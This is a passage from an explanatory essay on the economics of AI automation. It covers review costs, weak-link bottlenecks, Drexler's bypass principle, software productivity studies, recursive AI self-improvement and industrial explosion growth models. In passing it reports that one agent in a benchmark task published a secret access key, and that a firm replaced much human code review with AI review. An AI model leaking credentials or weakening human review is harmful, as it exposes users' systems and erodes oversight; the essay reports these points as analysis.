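where *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* the cost of reviewing its work, *p* the share of attempts that succeed, *F* the cost of repairing a failure and *H* the cost of having a person do the task from the start.

An unreliable model can be well worth using if a reviewer can spot its failures quickly. Suppose a task costs $400 when a person does it. The model costs $10 to run, a reviewer costs $60, and a person redoes any failed attempt for the full $400. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, the average cost is 10 + 60 + 0.2 × 400 = $150. At a 50% success rate, it is $270. Using the model saves money at any success rate above 17.5%.

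Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation with measured costs. A GDPval task cost $361 on average when an expert did it, and reviewing a model's version cost $86. The expert cost 474 times as much as GPT‑5 if nobody checked the model's work, but only 1.18 times as much once an expert reviewed every result and redid the bad ones. With the older GPT‑4o, which succeeded only 12.5% of the time, the same procedure cost more than using no AI. If we put GPT‑5.5's 84.9% success rate into the formula and assume a running cost of $1, the average cost per task falls to about $142, more than half of which is review.

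The company can also have the model try again before it calls in a person. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the average cost of getting a good result would approach *(M + R) / p*, or $87.50 in our example at 80% success. In practice, a model that misunderstood the form once may well do so again. Patwardhan and colleagues add that reviewers get faster with practice and can improve their instructions, which would lower the cost.

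The calculation is worse for the freelance projects. At a success rate of 15.8% and a price of $200, an AI attempt is worth about $32 to a buyer who would otherwise pay a freelancer. That $32 has to cover both the model and the review, but the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. A buyer could do better by giving the model only work it tends to do well, such as sound effects or simple logos. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in its best configuration, or roughly $350 per completed task, though the typical task takes a person less than two hours.

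All these calculations assume that the reviewer notices the failures. Suppose that one result in 100 contains an error that gets past the reviewer and later costs the company $20,000, perhaps because the application form gave the wrong limit for arsenic. That adds $200 to the average cost of every task. At 80% success the total rises from $150 to $350. At 50% it rises from $270 to $470, which makes the clerk cheaper. If two results in 100 contain such an error, AI is too expensive even at 80% success. Clerks make costly mistakes too, so the company should count only the difference between the two error rates.

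Experts who re-examined GPT‑5's losing GDPval entries rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT‑5 lost about 61% of the time, so nearly 2% of all its work was catastrophic before review. A reviewer would catch many of these errors, but some aren't visible in the result. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent successfully uploaded a software project to a shared site but also published a secret access key, which a reviewer who checked only whether the project had arrived would have missed.

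### Who uses it

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function in November 2025, and about 22% did in July 2026. A firm counts as a user whether one employee writes advertisements with a chatbot or a model handles every customer complaint, so the survey shows very little about how much each firm uses AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market release. It spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

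The Anthropic Economic Index gives a better idea of what people do with AI. It sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task and by whether the user hands over the work or collaborates on it. In its September 2025 report, 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface involved handing work over, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat application. The index covers only one company's customers, many of them programmers. It also can't show whether businesses kept the results or whether employees had to spend hours fixing them.

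Adoption of AI seems to lag behind what models can do, as it did with electricity and computers. A firm has to find suitable tasks, connect the model to its records and decide who answers for mistakes, and the price of running a model doesn't include the cost of that work. Subtracting 22% from GPT‑5.5's 84.9% doesn't measure the unused potential, because the first figure is a share of firms and the second is a share of comparisons between pieces of work.

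### Physical work

These benchmarks provide very little evidence about how well AI can do manual work. GDPval includes registered nurses, but it tests the documents they write, not physical care such as changing a dressing. An occupation could qualify for GDPval with as few as 60% of its tasks being digital. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour. Even a factory's desk work is still difficult for AI, and the best agent in Snorkel AI's test of manufacturing decisions passes 27.8% of the tasks.

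Industrial robots have long been good at welding car bodies and moving goods around warehouses, where engineers can arrange the surroundings and define the movements in advance. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, after years of mapping and testing on those streets. Household work is harder because every kitchen is different and a robot has to handle wet, soft or fragile things. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could control a two-armed robot as it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. This was a real advance in what robots can do, but it doesn't show that a robot can do the same job every day in thousands of homes for less than a cleaner charges.

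Failure also tends to cost more in physical work. Suppose a robot installs water units for the same $70 in running and review costs, but each failed attempt ruins a $600 unit and requires a $400 visit from an installer. The average cost is then $270 at 80% success and $570 at 50%, compared with $400 for using the installer from the start. The robot also can't make several attempts and let someone pick the best, as a model can with a report, because it has only one unit and one place to install it.

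### Why tasks don't add up to jobs

Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even very high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. AI that could do nine-tenths of a clerk's tasks, for example, might not be able to do nine-tenths of the clerk's job. Brand and Burnham still expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness.

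Someone has to work out what the task is before a model can start. GDPval tested how GPT‑5 performs with less context by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a particular figure in the files. GPT‑5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. A clerk might know that one water authority rejects forms without a local telephone number, although nobody wrote that down. Both benchmarks also leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues, which takes up much of the day in many jobs.

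Errors can accumulate when one task depends on another. A model that gets each of ten linked tasks right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, if its errors are independent. OSWorld 2.0 suggests that they often aren't. An agent with an independent 55% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would almost never complete a task, yet Claude Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of them. It evidently did some tasks very well and others badly. This is better for users than independent errors would be, especially if they can learn to predict which tasks the agent will do well.

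A person can also check the work after each step and stop an error from spreading. Drexler's idea of dividing work into bounded services would make this easier, because each service has a clear result to check. But the job then includes dividing up the work, checking the pieces and handling cases that fit none of the services. How much more the firm can produce depends heavily on how long people need for these tasks. A clerk who used to fill in five forms a day might now approve fifty, but spend the rest of the week on the phone with a water authority that has lost its copy of one form.

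## Bottlenecks and ways around them

One water authority that won't answer the phone can hold up a project however quickly AI fills in the forms. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about machines with many processors, which can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run one after another. The formula that now bears his name works for any job with a fast part and a slow part:

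*S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)*

Here *f* is the share of the original time spent on the part of the job that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster that part gets, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole job.

The water-purification project took 100 weeks, 40 of them for design and development. If AI makes those two stages ten times faster, they take 4 weeks and the project takes 64, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Even instant design and development would leave 60 weeks. If AI makes everything except deployment ten times faster, the other stages shrink from 75 weeks to 7.5 and the project takes 32.5 weeks, a speed-up of about 3.1 times. Deployment then takes up more than three quarters of the schedule, up from one quarter. At that point, cutting deployment by a third would save about 8 weeks, while making all the other stages ten times faster again would save less than 7.

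Amdahl's law assumes a fixed schedule. A real company could apply for permits while still testing prototypes, so some of those 25 weeks would add no delay.

### When tasks need each other

Economists make a similar argument about output. Pumps in a warehouse are of little use without people to install them, so building and installing are complements. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and for complements it is below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for output that looks like this with two tasks:

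*Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

If *σ* is ½, this simplifies to *Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)*. Suppose building and installing both start at 100, in arbitrary units, which makes output 50. If AI lets the company build ten times as much, output rises to about 91. Even unlimited building would only double the original output, to 100, because the company can't install any faster. Amdahl's law gives the same speed-ups when *f* is ½. The limit is tighter when the elasticity is lower. At *σ* = ¼, unlimited building would raise output by just 26%.

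The calculation assumes that the people who used to build pumps now do nothing. If there were as many builders as installers, and all the builders learn to install, installation also doubles and output reaches 200, four times the original. This helps explain why *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds a very substantial one-time rise in output when people keep only about a tenth of the tasks, even though it treats tasks as complements. The result depends on people being able to move to the remaining work, and a pump builder in one country may not be allowed to work as an installer in another.

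Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI and showed that hard-to-improve tasks can limit growth even when machines do most other tasks. They found that growth could still explode if AI automated all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since looked for weak links in American economic history. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They also estimate that if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them new tasks, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023 would have disappeared. The two economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks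 had been automated in each period, a step they call heroic, and they describe their numbers as preliminary. I would trust the direction of the result more than the 87% figure.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The harm could come sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) points out that Jones predicts a modest effect on growth in the medium term even though he expects AI to keep improving rapidly.

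*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. But people who accept that weak links exist can still disagree about how long each will last. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent growth model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

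### Drexler's bypass principle

Drexler expects people to find ways to do without many weak links. In Amdahl's law, a faster tool raises *s*, while a bypass shortens the part of the schedule that no tool could speed up. *The Bypass Principle* describes ways to do this with single jobs, processes and whole organisations.

The smallest way around a bottleneck is to split up a job. A programmer specifies, designs, codes, tests, debugs and manages colleagues, and a company can automate some of these tasks without waiting for a machine that does them all. Drexler thinks perhaps no existing job will ever be fully automated, even as AI takes over more of the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of the tasks also affects how much the company saves, because every hand-off between person and machine adds work. Suppose AI can translate a permit form, fill it in and check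 it against the rules. A clerk then hands over the work once and reviews it once. If only a person can fill in the form, the clerk has to hand over and review twice, and the company may save very little even though it has automated two of the three steps.

A company can also replace the process. Drexler's example is finding out what users want from new software, which usually takes a long series of meetings. He imagines AI systems interviewing all the users at the same time, combining their requests, pointing out contradictions and suggesting designs on the spot. The water company could consult ten districts in the time it now needs for one. If two districts want incompatible things, someone still has to choose between them.

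Some organisations will refuse to change, and Drexler expects competitors to replace them. A manufacturer's customers care about what it delivers and when, but hardly about how it runs its offices, so a new firm built around AI could take over the contract without asking them to change anything. If suppliers are the obstacle, a firm can do their work itself. Our company could make its own membranes, for example, but it would first have to build a factory, which might take longer than waiting for the supplier.

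Regulation is harder to replace. Designing for compliance reduces objections to the company's applications, but it doesn't shorten a legally required consultation period. Drexler also points out that new products sometimes fall outside the existing rules. Suppose the company sells household filters instead of village units, and the filters need no permit and take 5 weeks to distribute. If the other stages are ten times faster, the whole project takes 12.5 weeks, a speed-up of 8. But each family now has to remember to change its own filter, and nobody checks whether the water is safe.

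Apart from protein design, Drexler offers little evidence that AI already produces large bypasses. He cites a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which researchers worked with OpenAI's o1 model for several days and judged their own productivity gains to be good to excellent. He also expects AI to help people find bypasses, which would make reorganising faster too. This is his most important claim about bypasses, because reorganisation is what held back earlier technologies.

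### Does 90% automation multiply human effort tenfold?

Drexler writes that automating 90% of a production system could multiply the effect of human effort by about ten. Suppose the water project needs 10,000 hours of staff time and AI takes over 9,000 of them. The same staff could then run ten such projects, so the claim can be correct for throughput, the number of projects finished per year.

The tenfold gain depends on two conditions. First, automation must create no new work. If people spend one hour checking every ten hours' worth of work that AI does, they add 900 hours to their remaining 1,000, and the gain falls from 10 to about 5.3. Second, the staff must be able to share the remaining work. If all 1,000 hours must be done by two water engineers who were already fully booked, the company can't take on a second project until it finds more engineers.

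Elapsed time falls much less than working time. Suppose that people are working on the critical tasks for only 20 of a project's 100 weeks, and that the other 80 are spent waiting for membranes to age, moulds to arrive and officials to reply. Cutting the 20 weeks by 90% still leaves a project of 82 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The company can run ten projects side by side and supply ten times as many villages, but each village waits almost as long as before. That would suit a company with a long list of customers, but it might not suit a government that needs a quick response to an epidemic.

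Higher throughput can make each project slower. If every company that sells water units automates its paperwork, the water authority receives ten times as many applications with the same number of inspectors. The first company to automate gets ahead, but once all of them have done so, they wait in a longer queue. The authority could also use AI, if the law allows it.

### AI as normal technology

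Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known advocates of the view that AI will spread slowly. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that it will change society over decades, as electricity did, however quickly the models improve. According to the summary of their thesis on their site, AI as Normal Technology, a long chain of causes lies between a more capable model and any effect on society, and both benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed. They think this would still be true if AI began to improve itself.

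They divide the chain into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates this with lawyers. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan argues in slides for a World Bank conference that each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners had to reorganise their businesses before they benefited from electricity. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because developers could learn some things only by putting cars on roads, so slow adoption also slowed innovation. The slides cite an estimate that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI when it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, though the estimate predates today's agents.

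Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply the idea to programming, where AI is furthest along and regulation is light. They compare knowledge work to a sandwich, with execution as the filling between deciding what to do and delivering the result. AI compresses the filling, but they think deciding and delivering will resist automation in a way that better models alone can't overcome. In the water project, AI could write the control software in an afternoon, but the company would still have to choose which villages to serve and answer to them if the water made people ill.

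Drexler agrees with much of this, including that organisations will resist change and applications will take time. The two sides differ mainly over whether AI can help organisations change faster. Drexler thinks it can, and he expects new firms to replace those that don't adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits are institutions, laws and habits, which a better model doesn't change.

A reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't prove that a technology is continuous with earlier ones. That is logically correct. Both sides should expect slow adoption in the first few years, so it can't settle the argument.

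Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that some limits should stay outside the AI, where people can use them for control. A water authority's inspection is a bottleneck, but it is also how someone finds out that the lamp doesn't kill bacteria. Drexler concedes that obstacles have sometimes kept people from doing foolish things.

### What happened to output when firms adopted AI

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much extra code turns into finished software. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

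| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which is the *σ* = ¼ case above, where unlimited building raised output by only 26%. Their model also implies that a modest improvement near the end of the process can raise final output more than a huge one at the start, because its effect passes through fewer stages.

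Releases are an imperfect measure of final output. Many teams publish on a fixed schedule, so they could put twice as much into each release without changing the count. But Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. In most of them, new apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use.

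*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

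AI probably caused only part of that. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues in the same month, puts the gain at 1.46 times. Two other methods found smaller effects of adopting AI, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The increase doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company paid for as much AI as anyone wanted, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

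Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and then kept growing for months. Short trials would miss most of this gain, which may be one reason earlier studies disagree so much. Some experiments found that programmers were 21% to 56% faster with AI on isolated tasks, while one found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and that 12% could be due to chance.

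Meanwhile, the reviewers were overwhelmed, because the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The company responded by moving much of the review to AI. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

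Pull requests with a written human comment didn't get through any faster. Before the surge, nine in ten of them were merged within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That figure later peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company had roughly doubled its throughput per developer by sending work around written human review, as Drexler predicts.

It is harder to establish whether the bypass was safe. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, and developers weren't disproportionately busy fixing AI-written code. But neither measure would detect undiscovered security holes or code that nobody will understand in three years.

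Surveys cover more industries but measure less. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). At companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Across all companies, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as in 2025.

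This fits the weak-link account, in which employees finish their own tasks sooner but the company earns no more. It isn't conclusive, because the question was only whether AI added *any* profit, so a company whose gain grew from 1% to 4% would give the same answer in both years. Competition could also push companies to pass the savings on to customers, which would benefit the economy without raising profits.

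Some answers look more like companies bypassing bottlenecks. Nearly a third of respondents said their companies had decided against buying a software product because coding agents could build the same thing in-house. Demirer and colleagues would have missed this software because it would never appear in an app store. Of the 6% of respondents who reported the largest benefits, nearly three quarters said their companies had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Redesign may well have caused the larger benefits. But this group contains just 92 people, successful companies may have more money for redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on how to do it.

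### Telling bypass from slow diffusion

The most useful measurement would be the time from the first idea to routine use. If Drexler is right, companies should complete whole projects much sooner, including the stages that involve customers and officials. If diffusion is slow, design and development will take less time, and the later stages will take up a growing share of the schedule.

The GitHub figures give a rough test of whether the later stages are catching up. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so a little over a quarter of the percentage gain reached the final stage. With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so only a sixth did. If companies can bypass the bottlenecks, that share should increase as they redesign their work around agents. So far, the evidence favours the weak-links explanation, although agents that work alone are recent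 and redesign takes time.

It would also help to know which companies gain. On Drexler's account, young firms built around AI will take business from established ones, and the difference between new and old code at He and colleagues' company is a small hint of this. Surveys of established firms could easily miss such a change, because a manufacturer losing customers to a newcomer will truthfully report that AI has added nothing to its profits.

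A rise in national productivity would not by itself show that AI is bypassing the bottlenecks. In Fortune (2026), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that American data for 2025 suggest a shift from investing in AI to harvesting the results, though he wants several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, also found signs of AI in the revised figures by March 2026. But electricity and computers also raised productivity after long periods of investment, so the gains from AI would have to come much sooner or be much larger to be evidence of bypass.

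Brynjolfsson also describes a small group of users who have automated whole streams of work and now finish them in hours. If that spread to ordinary companies within two or three years, it would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Regulated industries would be a harder test than software, because the software company could let AI approve its code, but a company can't legally switch on the pump without the water authority's inspection.

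## Using AI to build more AI and more factories

Unlike water pumps, AI models and machine tools can help produce more of their own kind. A model can write code for its successor, and a lathe can cut parts for another lathe. If these feedback loops are strong enough, each round of growth makes the next one faster. A society that could double its factories every year would gain capacity even if it ran each factory rather badly.

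### AI that improves AI

Part of AI research is finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Halving the computing needed to train a model of a given quality doubles what researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Suppose AI did all of this research, and each doubling of efficiency let the same chips do twice as much of it. Progress would then speed up only if each doubling took less than twice as much research as the one before.

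Suppose each doubling of AI efficiency also doubles research capacity, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third just under 7, and in theory an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. If each needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows. In economists' terms, progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. It yields about 1.7 doublings in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

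So automating AI research isn't enough by itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it may not, because ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short. They work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. The condition multiplies three quantities:

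*r × e × c > 1*

Here *r* is the number of efficiency doublings that each doubling of research effort yields. The other two variables, *e* and *c*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher, and *c* is the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and *c* at 6.5. A model that scores one point higher then has to raise research effort by at least 15%. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so it must roughly double research effort.

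When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers now estimate that AI makes them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point, so a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

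Their conclusion is sensitive to *r*. They list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with the same growth in research inputs, *r* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which a fourfold gain would exceed. So it matters a great deal how much AI speeds up the research.

Anthropic's other figures suggest a speedup of much less than fourfold. In its August 2026 risk report, the company says that AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That same month, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises.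 In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborated", which means doing large parts under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

The two findings are compatible. If people spent no time on the 26% and nothing else got faster, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Help with the other work adds to that, but some of that work then has to wait for people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. If the true gain over those 16 points is less than twofold, it is less than 4.5% per point, below even the lower threshold.

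Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and outsiders have criticized earlier ones. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that AI research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', so they may eventually be able to check the 26% figure.

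A stronger loop could still run short of chips. OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If ten times as many AI researchers share the same chips, each can run a tenth as many experiments. Better ideas might make up for that, but Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure this trade-off, and it was inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements also bring their full benefit only in very large training runs, so a developer who stopped buying chips would gain less and less from them. Other improvements have a limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's top speed can become at most twice as fast.

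AI might also improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In that case, the water company would get excellent control software and designs but still wait just as long for membranes and permits.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a period when physical production grows at an accelerating rate because automated factories can build more automated factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect it to start later and run more slowly than the feedback loop in AI research, in what they call a rough research note, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). A developer can copy a finished model onto millions of chips, but a company with a perfect robot design would still need years to build a million robots.

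Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, while AI watches through cameras and tells each worker what to do next. They guess that this would roughly double what workers produce, that better-run firms would triple output, and that former office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. They round the combined increase to about tenfold.

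That is probably too high. Twice as many workers won't make twice as much unless they also get more machines. The threefold gain from better management comes from comparing top firms with average ones. Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a much smaller gap in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), his series on automated growth. He cites data showing that a plant in the top tenth of its industry gets about 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant, and he attributes only a third of the spread between plants to things like management that AI could improve. The two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, but a tripling would need far larger gaps than Binder's data show.

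In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories can build more robots together, with some making motors and others making the machines that make motors, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (misprinted as billions in the note), so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they use. Working day and night under AI management would shorten that to a year or less. The calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on, which would also have to double.

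Growth should then accelerate, because companies learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. This is superexponential growth, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. Mathematically, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, though the Earth would run out of room for them first.

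The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things copy themselves faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast such machines might multiply. Fruit flies can double in number in days, and rats in about six weeks. Unlike fruit flies, though, these machines would have to rebuild a whole economy as well as copy themselves. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong added that a factory running on solar panels has to collect enough energy to build its own replacement, which may take much longer than Davidson and Hadshar allow.

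### How fast factories could copy themselves

A simple formula from growth theory gives a first estimate of how quickly automated factories could multiply:

*g = s/v − d*

*g* is the growth rate, *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *v* is the capital-output ratio (how many dollars of buildings and machines it takes to produce a dollar of output a year), and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. If people reinvest all output, the capital-output ratio is 3, and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 1/3 − 0.05, or about 28% a year, and output doubles in roughly two and a half years.

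Private investment in the United States is about 18% of output, and at that rate the same formula gives growth of only 1% a year. Americans consume most of what they make, and building many more factories would be of little use without people to work in them. Automation removes the labor constraint. Once factories can also produce their own workforce, reinvesting nearly all output becomes physically possible, though people would still have to choose to do it.

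The ratio of 3 includes houses, shops and hospitals, which an economy aiming only to grow would not need to copy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, therefore uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. From these and related data, he works out how much steel, electricity and other inputs each industry uses per dollar of output, how much equipment it needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He then replaces the workers with robots and chips and looks for the mix of industries that can grow together fastest.

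This would be easy to calculate for a single industry. Suppose a factory with a dollar's worth of machines makes another dollar's worth each year, using up 40 cents of materials and wearing out 5 cents of equipment. That leaves 55 cents for new machines, so the factory can grow by 55% a year and double in about 15 months. Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once, so that steelmakers and machine builders, for example, each grow fast enough to supply the other.

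In the fastest mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the American economy today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with under 5%. The result is much faster than two and a half years because these industries need much less capital per dollar of output than the economy as a whole. In the simple formula, a capital-output ratio of about 1.5 would give the same result.

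Binder then adds costs one at a time. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| What the estimate includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants run round the clock, apart from maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
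| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Ordinary saving, with the rest consumed | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The "about every year" figure applies to an economy that consumes almost nothing. At the saving rates that are optimal in a standard economic model, growth is closer to the simple formula's estimate, though still far faster than any large economy has grown.

This all depends on machines being able to do all the work in these industries, including repairs and construction. Binder argues that a few exceptions would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because those who had lost their jobs could move to the remaining task. But if that task takes years of training, as certifying pressure vessels does, it will still be one of the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe.

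Another assumption is that owners will keep reinvesting. One reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the LessWrong version of Binder's first part, questioned whether people would buy that much, giving the example of a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there would be consumer demand for at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on companies and countries trying to keep up with one another.

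The calculation also assumes that the relationships in the tables will hold in a very different economy. The method has a good record in a more ordinary one. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But he didn't have to predict what would happen if the machinery industry's share of the economy grew sixteenfold.

The economy also could not grow at its maximum rate from the start. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy while holding consumption at its present level. It uses energy output as a proxy for the size of the whole economy, because everything needs energy and the energy industry is slow to expand. In the model, energy output first doubles in about four years with realistic construction delays, or roughly four to five if people also save at plausible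 rates. The second doubling takes about half as long.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that his first estimate was too cautious. A factory without people needs no offices or payroll department. When the economy doubles every year, a cheap machine that lasts five years may be a better buy than an expensive one that lasts thirty. Some production methods from 1947 become attractive again because they used more labour but less machinery. Together these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

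At such speeds, delays matter much more. Suppose factories could grow at 100% a year if new equipment started working as soon as it was built. A half-year delay cuts that to about 70%. If the factories then become twice as productive, growth rises only to about 113%, because much of the new equipment is always still waiting to start working.

Binder self-published the series and says he wrote the appendices with heavy help from AI. The series is mainly useful for showing what would be physically possible after full automation. Someone who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), similarly remarked that Binder's work does very little to show how likely an industrial explosion is.

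### What robot makers could build

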